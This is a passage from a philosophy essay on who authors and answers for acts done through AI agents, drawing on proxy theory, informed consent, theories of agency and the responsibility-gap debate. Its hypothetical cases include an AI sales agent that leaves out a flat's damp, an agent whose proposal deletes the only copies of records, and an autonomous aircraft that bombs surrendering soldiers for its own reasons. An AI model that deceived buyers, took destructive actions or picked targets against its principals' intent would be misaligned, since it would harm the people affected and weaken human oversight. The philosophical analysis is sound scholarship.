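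A company can be a proxy, so the firm that supplies an AI agent might accept the role instead. In an example from Garcia-Godinez, the proxy is an IT company that a client hires to install an AI system, which then breaches data protection rules. But suppliers may decline the role, as GitHub does in its terms for individual users.

A machine might also fit into Ludwig's theory as an object with a status function, like his example of a royal seal, which has its function without accepting anything. People could agree that messages from a seller's program commit the seller, just as a document with the king's seal commits the king. The program would be like a seal that selected which documents to stamp. This could explain why the seller has to honour the sale, but it would not make everything in the messages her own doing. If people honoured the seal without asking who had used it, a thief could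 commit the king to a war he had not declared.

If the machine is not a proxy, then either the person acted directly, using the machine as an instrument, or she is merely responsible for the consequences, as a dog's owner can be. A dog can be involved in either way. A man who sets his dog on a visitor has attacked the visitor. If the dog slips its lead and bites someone, the man may owe damages, but he hasn't attacked anybody. The difference lies in what he was using the dog to do, so we can't tell the two cases apart by examining the dog.

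The gun in case A is like the dog that its owner sets on a visitor. So is the evasive seller's program, since she was relying on it not to disclose the damp. The honest seller is harder to place. She did send the program to deal with the buyer, so it was not like a dog that had escaped. It seems best to say that she sold the flat by means of the program, which, during the sale, did something she was not using it to do. She is then the author of the sale but not of the concealment, though she has to bear the consequences of the concealment.

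### Letting machines be proxies anyway

Some philosophers deny that a proxy must accept its role, and machine speech is a good test of whether they are right. When a voice assistant announces that a film starts at eight, some philosophers call this an assertion by the machine, because the machine sounds like a person and is just as useful. Others think this similarity is not enough and treat the announcement as a proxy assertion on behalf of the people who designed the machine or put it to use. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* defends a related view, that speech technology can do enough of what a human speaker does to serve as a proxy for people and companies.

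This view is attractive because it always finds a human who is responsible for the words. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that it finds the right one. He imagines a chatbot that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, which is the Hong Kong time. When the user complains, the chatbot promises to be more careful in future. A promise creates an obligation to a particular person, and it is hard to believe that the manufacturer has made one to this user. Löhr argues that we can't make sense of such conversations without attributing the promise to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader concept of responsibility, and he prefers the second option.

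Even if we have no other words for these conversations, it doesn't follow that anyone has promised anything. A parking machine that displays "Thank you" has not thanked anybody. Löhr's example is more damaging to the idea that everything a machine utters is an assertion or promise by the person behind it.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) are more cautious in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that a machine's "assertion" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people, not the machine, accept responsibility for it. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. The honest seller accepted that a program would write to buyers for her, but she and the buyer would disagree about whether, by doing so, she accepted responsibility for every sentence it wrote.

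In *Avatars as Proxies*, Sweeney (2023) relaxes the requirement much further. She follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, for whom a full proxy both stands for something and can stand in for it. The word "cup" stands for a cup but can't replace it, while oat milk can replace cow's milk but doesn't represent it. An avatar that predicted its owner's decisions and attended meetings in her place would do both, so Sweeney concludes that it would be a full proxy and its actions would count as the owner's. Whether something is a full proxy depends partly on social convention, so a machine could become one because people had started to treat it as one.

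Sweeney considers this dangerous, because a proxy often has to act without knowing what the person it represents would want. Suppose you tell your proxy how to vote, and just before the vote your candidate withdraws or turns out to be a fraud. A human proxy would use common sense or ask your friends. An avatar would have to rely on some automated way of deciding. Sweeney thinks you would be responsible for the result even if you would never have voted that way.

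Her conclusion could equally be a reason to doubt that the avatar's acts are its owner's. She defends it by arguing that people look for someone to hold accountable and that the owner is the obvious candidate. She adds that even if an avatar is more like an employee than a proxy, employers are responsible for what their employees do. But Garcia-Godinez uses the employment relationship to illustrate ownership without authorship. The comparison supports the claim that the owner is liable, and leaves open whether the owner did what the avatar did.

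Sweeney also warns that employers might encourage their staff to use avatars so that there would be an employee to blame when things went wrong. She calls such an employee a scapegoat. A scapegoat takes the blame for what other people have done, so the word would be wrong if convention were enough to make the employee the moral author of whatever the avatar did.

### The flat sale with two kinds of agent

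Suppose the honest seller had hired a human estate agent and given him the same instruction and papers. He reads the survey, and when the buyer asks about the flat's condition, he sends a favourable reply that leaves out the damp. The table compares this with the original case B.

| Theory | Human estate agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | The sale binds the seller. The estate agent is the author of the deceit, which went beyond his commission. | The sale may still bind the seller, but the deceit has no author. |
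| Ludwig | The seller sold the flat through a proxy and can disavow the details of his reply. | There is no proxy. The reply commits the seller only if people accept such messages as hers. |
| Garcia-Godinez | The seller is the author of the sale, and the estate agent is the author of the deceit and owes compensation for it. | There is no proxy action. The seller acted directly or owns the consequences. |
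| Bazargan-Forward | The seller gave the estate agent's work its purpose, which was innocent. | The program made no promise, so the theory does not apply. |
| Blomberg | The seller is accountable for what she foreseeably caused, but not for any wrongful purpose. | The verdict is the same. |

When a human estate agent reads about the damp and decides not to mention it, the deceit can be attributed to him. The honest seller can say that he deceived the buyer and that she did not, and she may feel deceived herself. With the AI agent, nobody decided to hide the damp, but the absence of another author is no evidence that the seller is the author of the concealment.

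The scope of what the seller authorised is the same in both versions, since she did not authorise anyone or anything to mislead the buyer. An estate agent should know this without being told. The seller has less reason to assume that a program will respect limits she has not mentioned, so if she used one, the buyer has a stronger complaint that her instruction was careless, though not that she was deceitful.

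The evasive seller is also in a worse position when she uses a program, because she has no co-author. A human estate agent who hid the damp for her would have understood what he was doing and could have refused. They would share the blame, and on Garcia-Godinez's account the deceit itself would be his, because she had no power to authorise it. A program is only her instrument, and no one else's choice comes between her and the buyer, so she is more clearly the author of the deceit than if she had hired a person. Bazargan-Forward's theory does not apply when there is no promise, yet she is certainly no less responsible, which is a further reason to prefer Blomberg's version.

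Suppose the honest seller reads the reply the next morning, before the buyer has signed anything. She notices that the damp is missing and decides to let the message stand. Ludwig's point about endorsement applies whether a person or a program wrote the reply. She was not the author of the omission when the message went out, but she is now hiding the damp herself.

In case C the principal is the company, and the reviewer is its proxy. Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both allow that one proxy can authorise another, but such a chain can continue only through agents who accept their roles. Here it ends with the reviewer, who uses the AI agent to delete the records. Whether the deletion counts as the company's act depends on the scope of his authority. Garcia-Godinez holds that a spokesperson who disregards relevant information, or follows her instructions carelessly, becomes the author of what she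 announces. By the same reasoning, if the company told the reviewer to read each proposal before approving it, his careless click makes him the author of the deletion, in the sense that he is the one who owes compensation. If the company gave him hundreds of proposals a day and never expected him to read them, he acted within his authority, and the deletion was the company's act.

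## Holding the position of principal and acting as a full agent

The reviewer in case C could approve the deletion because the company gave him the job, and he did so by clicking a button. Neither fact depended on what was going on in his mind, so the approval would have been equally valid whether he was reading the proposal for the third time or thinking about lunch.

Doctors and medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, because a patient who signs a consent form may not have decided anything.

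### Two senses of consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that "informed consent" has two different meanings. In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorisation, in which the patient substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorises a professional to carry it out. In the second sense, which they call effective consent, it is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital, regulator or legal system.

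They show by example that someone can give the first kind of consent without the second. Carol is nineteen, and her twin sister Martie, who has only one kidney, urgently needs a transplant after a car accident. Carol has expected for years that this might happen. After discussing it in detail with the transplant team and her friends, she agrees to donate a kidney. But in their state nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery, and her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital for operating without authorisation. Carol understood the decision and made it herself, but her consent was not effective.

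The reverse could happen under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp describe. A signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, whether or not the patient did. Even if nobody had told the patient anything, the consent was valid as long as a reasonable person would have agreed if informed. Some health professionals spoke of "consenting the patient", meaning getting a signature.

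Even a patient who understands a treatment may not be authorising it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who goes along with a doctor's orders to a child who submits to a spanking at school without giving permission for it. Authorising also means taking on some responsibility for what the other person does, and someone who doesn't understand this has not given informed consent in the first sense. A reviewer who thinks of "approve" as the button that brings up the next item is not authorising the deletion of records in that sense either, even though the system will delete them.

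Critics had called informed consent a legal fiction because the law treats patients as having decided autonomously whether or not they did. Faden and Beauchamp could reply that there is no fiction, since calling consent effective does not imply that it was autonomous. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* (2006) argues that it does. The same dispute could arise over a log entry marked "approved". The entry is false if it implies that someone judged the deletion to be right when nobody did, but it may be accurate if it records only a click.

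Faden and Beauchamp think institutions should model their consent rules on autonomous authorisation. Good rules would produce few false negatives, like Carol, and few false positives, like the patient who signed without understanding. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges this model for clinical research and proposes asking whether the transaction was fair. That may be a better test of whether a researcher can go ahead. But a researcher can deal fairly with someone who isn't really deciding, so a fair transaction doesn't prove authorship.

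The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because consent rules exist to protect the patient. If her consent turns out to be empty, she is the one with a complaint. In case C the company and its customers suffer the harm, and the reviewer would be defending himself against them by arguing that his own approval was empty. We should therefore be more suspicious of his defence.

A person can validly authorise an action while exercising very little agency. Whether that person is also the action's moral author depends on how much agency authorship requires.

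### What makes an act fully someone's own

According to Ferrero's *Action*, philosophers of action are mainly interested in full agency, and its clearest cases involve explicit deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes autonomous acts of this kind from involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity like a spider's, and merely intentional action. The reviewer's click is at least intentional, since he meant to press the button. Philosophers disagree about what else it would need to be fully his own.

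Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), examines people's attitudes to their own motives. Someone can want a drug and also want that desire not to be the one that moves them. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a desire about which desire should move you. He compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict struggles against it and experiences it as a force other than his own. The willing addict is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded. The wanton addict takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him.

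Suppose the reviewer clicks because he wants to empty his queue. On Frankfurt's account, he identifies with that motive if it is the one he wants to act on. He doesn't have to reflect on it at the time, because Frankfurt allows that some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought. His preference about his motives may even be capricious. A reviewer who was happy to act on the wish to empty his queue would therefore identify with his motive even if he had no idea what he had deleted. Identification connects him to his motive, which may have little to do with what he approves.

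Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that a person may not identify with it either. He distinguished instead between what people want and what they value. A compulsive person acts unfreely because his own desires prevent him from getting what he values most. If the reviewer thinks careful checking matters more than a short queue but clicks anyway, he isn't doing what he values most. This looks like ordinary weakness, though, and few people would let him disown the click because of it. Watson conceded that his distinction is not enough to separate weakness of will from compulsion.

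David Velleman, in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), is troubled by what he calls the standard story, on which an action is behaviour caused by a desire and a belief. He describes meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. He replies more and more sharply, and they part in anger. He realises only later that weeks of accumulated grievances had already hardened into a resolution to end the friendship. His desires caused his words, but the words seem to have come from his resentment rather than from him.

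Velleman therefore looked for a motive that could play the part of the agent. A person couldn't stand back from this motive and reject it, since the agent is the one who does the standing back. He chose the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever motives seem to provide them. To be a full agent in this sense, the reviewer would have to click because approving made sense to him. "It was next in the queue" would be enough if any reason counts, but a great deal of office work would fail the test if he has to be looking for the best reason.

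In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby quotes Velleman's description of his problem as one "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" and thinks he was looking in the wrong place. She rejects the standard story and would start from the agent's place in the world. Her warning is useful in the reviewer's case. He works in an office where a click deletes records, and we can't find out what he did just by examining his motives.

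Christine Korsgaard's theory is the most demanding. In *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, Korsgaard (2014) contrasts the view that a person is an agent when her mental states cause her movements with the view that she makes herself an agent by following certain principles. Korsgaard thinks we need both. A person, like a city, can contain competing forces, and a movement is hers when it comes from her constitution as a whole rather than from one force within her. As *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* summarises it, to act is to constitute yourself as the cause of some end. This requires taking suitable means to the end (Kant's hypothetical imperative) and acting autonomously, on a principle you could will as a law for everyone (his categorical imperative).

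The reviewer's principle might be "approve whatever appears, to finish early". The company relies on approvals because it believes that reviewers check what they approve. If all reviewers acted on his principle, the company would soon have no reason to rely on approvals. He couldn't will that everyone act on it and still get what he wants from the approval system, so by Korsgaard's standard, his click is not fully his action.

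But this seems to excuse anyone whose principle is bad enough. Fritz McDonald argues that Korsgaard's approach leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or irrational actions, and that Kantians should borrow from Frankfurt. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, tries to repair the theory by distinguishing rules that make an activity what it is from rules that regulate it. On her version, an autonomous agent can violate the categorical imperative. Korsgaard's theory needs some such repair, because greater carelessness shouldn't make the reviewer's approval less his own.

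Michael Bratman puts less weight on the moment of action. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from three features of adult humans: they reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies, and they see themselves as persisting through time. Plans settle questions in advance, and policies can set how much weight to give different considerations. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman holds that plans and policies make up a large part of a person's standpoint, and that people govern themselves when a reasonably coherent standpoint guides what they do. On this view, an approver would need a settled view of what should go through, and that view would have to guide the decision to click.

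Millgram finds that theories of this kind share a picture of a person who has fitted their goals, evaluations and policies into one consistent pattern and acts from it. Not many people are this consistent in ordinary life.

### Four conditions for an approval

These theories and the work on consent suggest four conditions. An approver should understand, at least in outline, what he is letting happen. He should have reasons of his own that bear on the action, so wanting to clear the queue isn't enough. He should have real power to refuse. He should also either attend to the request when it arrives or be acting on an earlier policy that covers it.

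Frankfurt would dispute the condition about refusing. The willing addict can't refuse the drug, but he may still be morally responsible for taking it, since his craving moves him partly because he wants it to. Similarly, if the "reject" button had stopped working without the reviewer's knowledge, he could still be the author of an approval he gave gladly. The condition matters more for a reviewer who wanted to say no but couldn't, perhaps because his manager fires people who hold up the queue.

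All four conditions come in degrees. Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial autonomy, and they reject the view that true informed consent is never possible. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) suggest describing any agent by a profile of capacities, such as representing its situation, planning and learning from feedback. Each capacity can be more or less developed. Their examples include sponge larvae and robot vacuum cleaners. How fully a person exercises such capacities can also vary a good deal over a working day.

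Suppose the first request the reviewer receives in the morning is to delete forty duplicate customer records. He opens several, checks that other copies exist, and approves the request. By mid-afternoon he has approved fifty-nine requests, none of which has caused trouble. The sixtieth looks like the others, but it would delete the only copies of the records. He looks at it for three seconds and approves it.

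| Condition | First request | Sixtieth request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | He knows which records will go and why. | He knows that it is a deletion. |
| Own reasons | The records are duplicates. | The queue is long, and the other requests were fine. |
| Real power to refuse | He can reject it and explain why. | He can reject it, but he would have to read it to find a reason. |
| Attention or earlier policy | He reads the request. | He barely looks, and he has a policy only if he settled on one earlier. |

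The log entries for the two approvals could be identical apart from the time. He had the same authority in the morning and the afternoon, so both approvals are valid, but he met the four conditions much better in the morning.

His reasons in the afternoon still have some value, because fifty-nine sound proposals would be some evidence that the next one is sound too. A reviewer who approves everything because the proposals are good may have the same approval rate as one who has stopped looking, so we have to ask what would have made him refuse. If he would have noticed a request to delete every customer in the database, he was still responding to reasons to some extent. He is clearly the author of letting the agent's next proposal through, but much less clearly the author of destroying the only copies of those records.

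### Unread contracts and habits

This standard may seem too strict. People sign contracts they haven't read and drive home without remembering the journey, and we don't doubt that those actions are their own. If the sixtieth approval isn't really the reviewer's, perhaps most of what people do in a day isn't theirs either.

Habit is easier to deal with, because a person doesn't have to rehearse her reasons while she acts. As Wong says of Anscombe's "Why?" question, it is enough that they are available to her. A driver who brakes at a red light while planning dinner can say afterwards why she braked. The reviewer can say why he clicked, but if someone asks why those records had to be removed, he can only say that the agent proposed it and its proposals are usually fine. Wong also reports growing criticism of the assumption that the conditions for healthy adult human agency are the conditions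 for agency in general. Authorship calls for similar caution, because theories of full agency describe people at their most deliberate, and we credit and blame one another for many less deliberate actions.

The example of contracts is harder. Suppose a woman takes out a phone contract without reading it, and one clause allows the company to sell her location data. She is the author of that agreement. The clause may bind her too, but hardly anyone would say that she had decided to sell her data, or that agreeing to the clause showed anything about her character. She meets the four conditions for getting a phone but not for selling her data. The objection is therefore right that people can be the authors of agreements they haven't read, but they need not be the authors of everything in them.

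### Acting on an earlier policy

Bratman's theory can explain how even a three-second approval could be fully the reviewer's own. In one of his examples, someone expects to be short of time at an evening interview, so he decides that morning how to answer certain questions. He forms this intention expecting it to work through a later one, and when the questions come, he answers as planned in order to follow through on his decision. Bratman compares this to two people acting together, although he doesn't think there are literally two agents. The influence also runs only one way, since what the person does in the evening can't change what he decided that morning.

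Suppose that on Monday the reviewer checks five hundred of the agent's past deletions, finds no mistakes, and decides to approve any deletion of fewer than a hundred duplicates as long as there is a backup. On Wednesday he takes three seconds to confirm that a request fits this description, then clicks. It would be unfair to complain that he wasn't thinking, because he did the thinking on Monday. But if he has only drifted into clicking by the fortieth request, he isn't acting on any earlier decision.

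A policy can be very broad. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise her doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment. Similarly, the reviewer might decide to trust the agent about everything. But the patient is handing over her own right to decide, whereas the company was paying the reviewer to check.

A person can also arrange things so that he has no further decision to make. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Bratman counts this as managing oneself over time but not as governing oneself, because Ulysses was not in control of himself while the sirens sang. A reviewer who writes a script to click "approve" for him is in much the same position. The deletions may still be his doing, as it was Ulysses' doing that he heard the sirens and survived. But they are his because he wrote the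 script, just as the shooting in case A is the owner's because he rigged the gun.

The reply from Bratman works less well when something unforeseen happens. The plan for the interview worked because the evening went as expected. Suppose on Tuesday the company merges two databases, and the agent starts to mistake different customers with the same name for duplicates. The sixtieth request describes the records as duplicates, so it fits the wording of the reviewer's policy, but the reviewer never considered this kind of error.

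If the reviewer has heard about the merger and should see that it undermines his policy, following the policy anyway is a kind of stubbornness. Bratman says the same of a law student who sticks to an old choice of specialism after new information has given him conclusive reason to change it. If the reviewer hasn't heard about the merger, the policy explains why he clicked, but it doesn't show that he had decided anything about records like these. If he had instead estimated on Monday that one deletion in a thousand would be wrong and decided that this was acceptable, he would have chosen to run that risk and couldn't disown an error of that kind when it happened.

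Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, offers a rival explanation, based on self-trust, of why an earlier intention should continue to represent a person. Someone who follows through on an intention trusts their earlier self and aims not to regret having done so. This helps to distinguish between the reviewer's mistakes. After the one-in-a-thousand error, he may be sorry about the records without regretting that he relied on Monday's decision. After the merger, he will probably wish he hadn't relied on it, because on Monday he knew nothing about merged databases. The test is imperfect, since people also regret sensible decisions once they know how things turned out.

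Medicine also gives earlier decisions a limited role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, when a patient lacks the capacity to decide, authority can pass to a proxy or to her advance directive, a statement she made beforehand about her treatment. But if she has that capacity and changes her mind, doctors can't normally act on her earlier consent, however often she gave it.

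### When inattention is no excuse

The reviewer may have fallen well short of full agency in deleting those records and still have no excuse for it, because he was awake, at his desk and able to read. Nobody blames an unconscious patient for leaving matters to her advance directive, but he was not in her position.

Frankfurt separates similar questions when he argues that a person can be morally responsible for an act even though his will was not free. He also says that a wanton's lack of concern about his own motives may come from an incapacity to reflect or from "mindless indifference". That difference matters for excuses, though he wasn't discussing them there. One reviewer might be unable to concentrate because he has a high fever, while another finds the requests boring. They give the same glance to the same request and know equally little about it, but the bored reviewer could have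 read it.

On Greenspan's reading of Frankfurt's later essays, moral responsibility seems to require that people identify wholeheartedly with their motives. If that were right, the bored reviewer could excuse himself by saying that he wasn't wholehearted. That excuse would be too convenient, which is a good reason not to make wholeheartedness a condition of blame.

We can sometimes trace the bored reviewer's fault back to a moment when he met the four conditions. Perhaps at the tenth request he thought, "These are always fine, I'll stop reading." He knew that an unread request could contain a mistake, and he decided for reasons of his own. He is then the author of that decision, and a wrong deletion is one of its foreseeable results. But attention often fades without any such decision. He is then at fault for not reading the sixtieth request, because he knew that reading it was his job and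 he could have done it. The company can fairly be angry that he didn't look, though it has no reason to think he wanted its records deleted.

Another reviewer might avoid reading on purpose so that he can later say he didn't know. On Bratman's account, he has a policy of letting everything through, which he adopted for a reason of his own. He can't say that the merger was outside what he had in mind, since he chose not to consider what he was approving. So although a standard that requires understanding seems to reward him for not reading, the deletion is more fully his than it would be if he had merely been bored.

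The reviewer is hardest to blame if the company gives him four hundred requests a day and dismisses anyone who falls behind. His power to refuse is then mostly nominal, and he couldn't have understood every request however hard he tried. He may still be at fault for something, such as never telling anyone that the checks had become worthless. But the manager who designed the queue may have understood exactly how it would work and could have arranged it differently. If so, she is the author of a process that approves deletions without anyone reading the requests.

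The manager's responsibility doesn't by itself reduce the reviewer's. Frankfurt imagines two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same moment. Either switch alone would have turned on the light. He holds that each person is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible. If the reviewer deserves less blame than the manager, it is because she gave him so little chance to understand or refuse the requests.

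## Whether learning machines break responsibility, and control as the test

The manager in case C could answer for her queue because she understood how it would work. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody understands a learning machine well enough to answer for it.

He starts with simpler devices. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. A manual that describes what a device will do gives its operator control over it, and responsibility comes with the control. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that changes with experience. Set out in steps, the argument is as follows:

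1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine alters its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. Often no human can supervise it, because it has information that the operator lacks or works too fast.
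4. The maker and the operator therefore lack control over what it does.
5. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, and he expects it to widen because societies will not give up such machines. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so these aren't ordinary defects.

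The program in case B may learn nothing during the sale, but the seller still can't predict its sentences, so the argument, if sound, covers her too. It doesn't cover the owner in case A, who knows exactly what the gun will do.

The argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to control. The maker of the robot dog may have been unable to predict the galloping, but anyone who lets a robot experiment with its gait in people's homes can predict that it will sometimes run into somebody. Matthias rejects this sort of answer in a footnote, arguing that statistics about lifts are no guarantee against errors. But responsibility seldom requires a guarantee. A drunk driver doesn't know whether she will hit anyone, or whom, and nobody thinks this excuses her.

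Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. It seems to me the more important one, because the manufacturer decided to sell the lifts.

He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A law could require the lift's owner to compensate the executive even if the owner controlled nothing. So the argument, if it works, applies to blame and authorship rather than to compensation.

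### A weapon that chooses its targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has given a mistaken order. The machine had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

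Sparrow considers blaming an autonomous weapon's programmers, the officer who sent it out, or the weapon itself. The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, it can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. We hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, but a shell doesn't choose where to land. He argues that we could hold the weapon itself responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that he doubts any machine will have.

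He concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, and an army that can't meet this condition treats its enemies like vermin.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also denies that responsibility can pass to a machine, in this case a language model. He argues that being responsible means having a place in a practice where others can challenge you, demand reasons and impose sanctions. A more capable model would still lack that place unless people gave it one. This is probably a better argument than Sparrow's, since it doesn't depend on guesses about whether machines can suffer.

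Sparrow's account of the officer is less convincing. In a note, he suggests that an autonomous agent is the author of what it does, and that nobody else can then be responsible for it. He admits that this oversimplifies, because others may share the responsibility. But he also holds that the weapon is somewhere between a tool and a moral agent. When Smith shot Clifford at Jones's prompting, Smith's choice made the shooting his own because he understood it and could answer for it. If the weapon can't be the author of the bombing, it is hard to see how the officer could have lost authorship to it.

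Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who can make decisions but isn't morally responsible for them. He says that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Most people would surely say that a warlord who gives rifles to ten-year-olds and sends them into a village is responsible for what happens there. He can't control the children once they have gone, but he chose to send soldiers he couldn't control.

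Some officers would have a better defence. Suppose an officer has tested the weapon for years, with many staged surrenders, and it has never fired on any of them. If it then bombs the column, he isn't the author of a massacre, because he neither wanted this nor had reason to expect it. But the same would be true if a shell with a hidden defect had killed the soldiers. His defence comes from what he knew and intended, and the weapon's autonomy adds nothing to it.

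Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat becomes too fast for human decisions. He also points out that approval may not help much even while it is required. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the mark is wrong, the pilot has made the final decision based on a judgement that wasn't theirs. The reviewer in case C has the same difficulty when the agent describes a set of records as duplicates.

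### Control over a risk

Some philosophers reply that the officer has more control than Matthias and Sparrow allow. Suppose a person controls an outcome if they could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur if they didn't give that order. By this definition the officer doesn't control whether the weapon bombs this particular column, since in slightly different conditions it would have found another target or none. But he controls whether an armed machine is out searching for targets, and so whether there is a risk that it will attack the wrong ones. He can therefore be responsible for taking that risk, even if he isn't responsible for this particular bombing.

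This is enough to refute the claim that the officer is responsible for nothing. It also explains why, in case B, the honest seller must answer for letting a program write to strangers. But it may understate responsibility for the particular harm. If a woman drops bricks from a roof into a crowded street, she controls whether the people below are in danger but not which of them she hits. When a brick kills a postman, we say that she killed him, and it would be strange to say she was responsible only for a risk.

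She is the author of his death because she knew that a brick would probably hit somebody and went ahead without good reason. An officer who knows that his weapon is bad at recognising surrender, and sends it out anyway, is in much the same position. The officer who tested his weapon for years took a small risk for a serious purpose. Both officers controlled the risk to the same degree, so control can't be what makes only one of them the author of the killing.

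A related reply is that people who use machines remain their supervisors. They set the machine's goals and can watch it, stop it or change its instructions. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, thinks such supervision can make a moral difference. He would prohibit weapons that operate with no human involved but accept some that a human supervises, under restrictive conditions.

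A supervisor who can stop a machine still has to know when to stop it. Baum and colleagues draw on the theory of supervisory control, in which Sheridan assigns the supervisor five tasks: planning the work, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well over time, because attention drifts and odd results start to look normal. It also becomes less practical as the machine takes over more of the work. The seller in case B planned a little and monitored nothing, so she was a supervisor only in the sense that she could have supervised.

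### Is there a gap at all?

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) denies that the technology itself creates a responsibility gap. Artillery and strategic bombing had already distanced soldiers from the people they killed, and AI increases that distance without changing the moral structure. If no one can be held accountable, it is because an institution arranged things that way, deliberately or through negligence.

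This fits the manager in case C, who designed a queue that nobody could check. But an institution can be at fault for leaving nobody accountable for an act without having committed the act itself. If a hospital's records are so poor that nobody can tell which nurse gave the wrong drug, the hospital is to blame for the records, but a nurse still gave the drug.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap because responsibility takes several forms, and people can adapt these to new kinds of machine as they have to companies. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a gap, and a harm for which nobody is responsible isn't enough. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame for that, and society bears the loss. We feel that a responsible person is missing only when a machine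 does something for which a human in its place would have been responsible.

By that standard, case B has a narrow gap. A human estate agent would have been the author of the deceit, but the honest seller used a program, so the deceit has no author. Those who deny the gap therefore seem to be right about answerability and liability, but wrong about authorship.

How much this matters probably depends on the harm. A refund and a frank explanation may be enough for the buyer, even if she has nobody to resent. Sparrow says that when soldiers die, their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. An officer can tell them why he used the weapon, but if it chose the target for reasons nobody shared, he can't give them a reason why their son was the one to die. They may then blame whoever was nearest to the controls.

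### Too many people to ask

In a paper with Baum and colleagues, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener worries less about a shortage of responsible people than about the standing risk of having too many. Suppose a user gives an AI agent sensible instructions, and a fault in the system prevents it from following them. The user must answer for the failure although she did nothing wrong, and so must the provider, whose system failed. One party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. The remaining problem is to decide who should answer first.

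The argument depends on Kiener's reply to an objection from Shoemaker. Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has an opportunity to respond to a danger they couldn't foresee. Kiener distinguishes the opportunity to react to a danger from the earlier opportunity to take precautions. A driver may have no chance to react to a child who runs out from behind a van, but she had earlier chances to check her brakes and slow down near the school. Those precautions were already a response to the reasons against hitting children. Kiener therefore considers her answerable for the accident, even if she took every precaution and isn't to blame.

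Kiener has a point here, since we would think badly of a careful driver who walked away from the accident saying that it had nothing to do with her. He adds that the people whose interests she was supposed to protect can oblige her to respond. She can do so by justifying what she did, offering an excuse, denying that she caused the harm, showing that it was outside her responsibilities, or apologising.

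But many people can owe an answer for a harm that has no author. In case B, the honest seller, the firm that supplied the program and the engineers who trained it could all apologise to the buyer, though none of them hid the damp from her. Baum and colleagues say that answerability closes the gap in accountability, and they distinguish answerability from blame. They don't claim that everyone who must answer for a harm is its author.

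### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose filling the gap by agreement. If an army has weapons of the kind Sparrow describes, a president or general would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, as a condition of holding office. They compare this to a blank cheque, where it is clear who has signed even though the amount is left open.

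Champagne and Tonkens don't think the official needs any causal connection with the atrocity beyond this agreement to accept blame. People can relate two things by deciding to, as when they make the word "chair" stand for chairs. Scapegoating works the same way, but a scapegoat has no choice, and they think the official's free and informed consent makes the arrangement fair. Their precedent is the ship's captain who accepts blame for what her officers do. The official would also receive the praise if the weapons did something admirable. If nobody would sign on these terms, the army shouldn't use the weapons.

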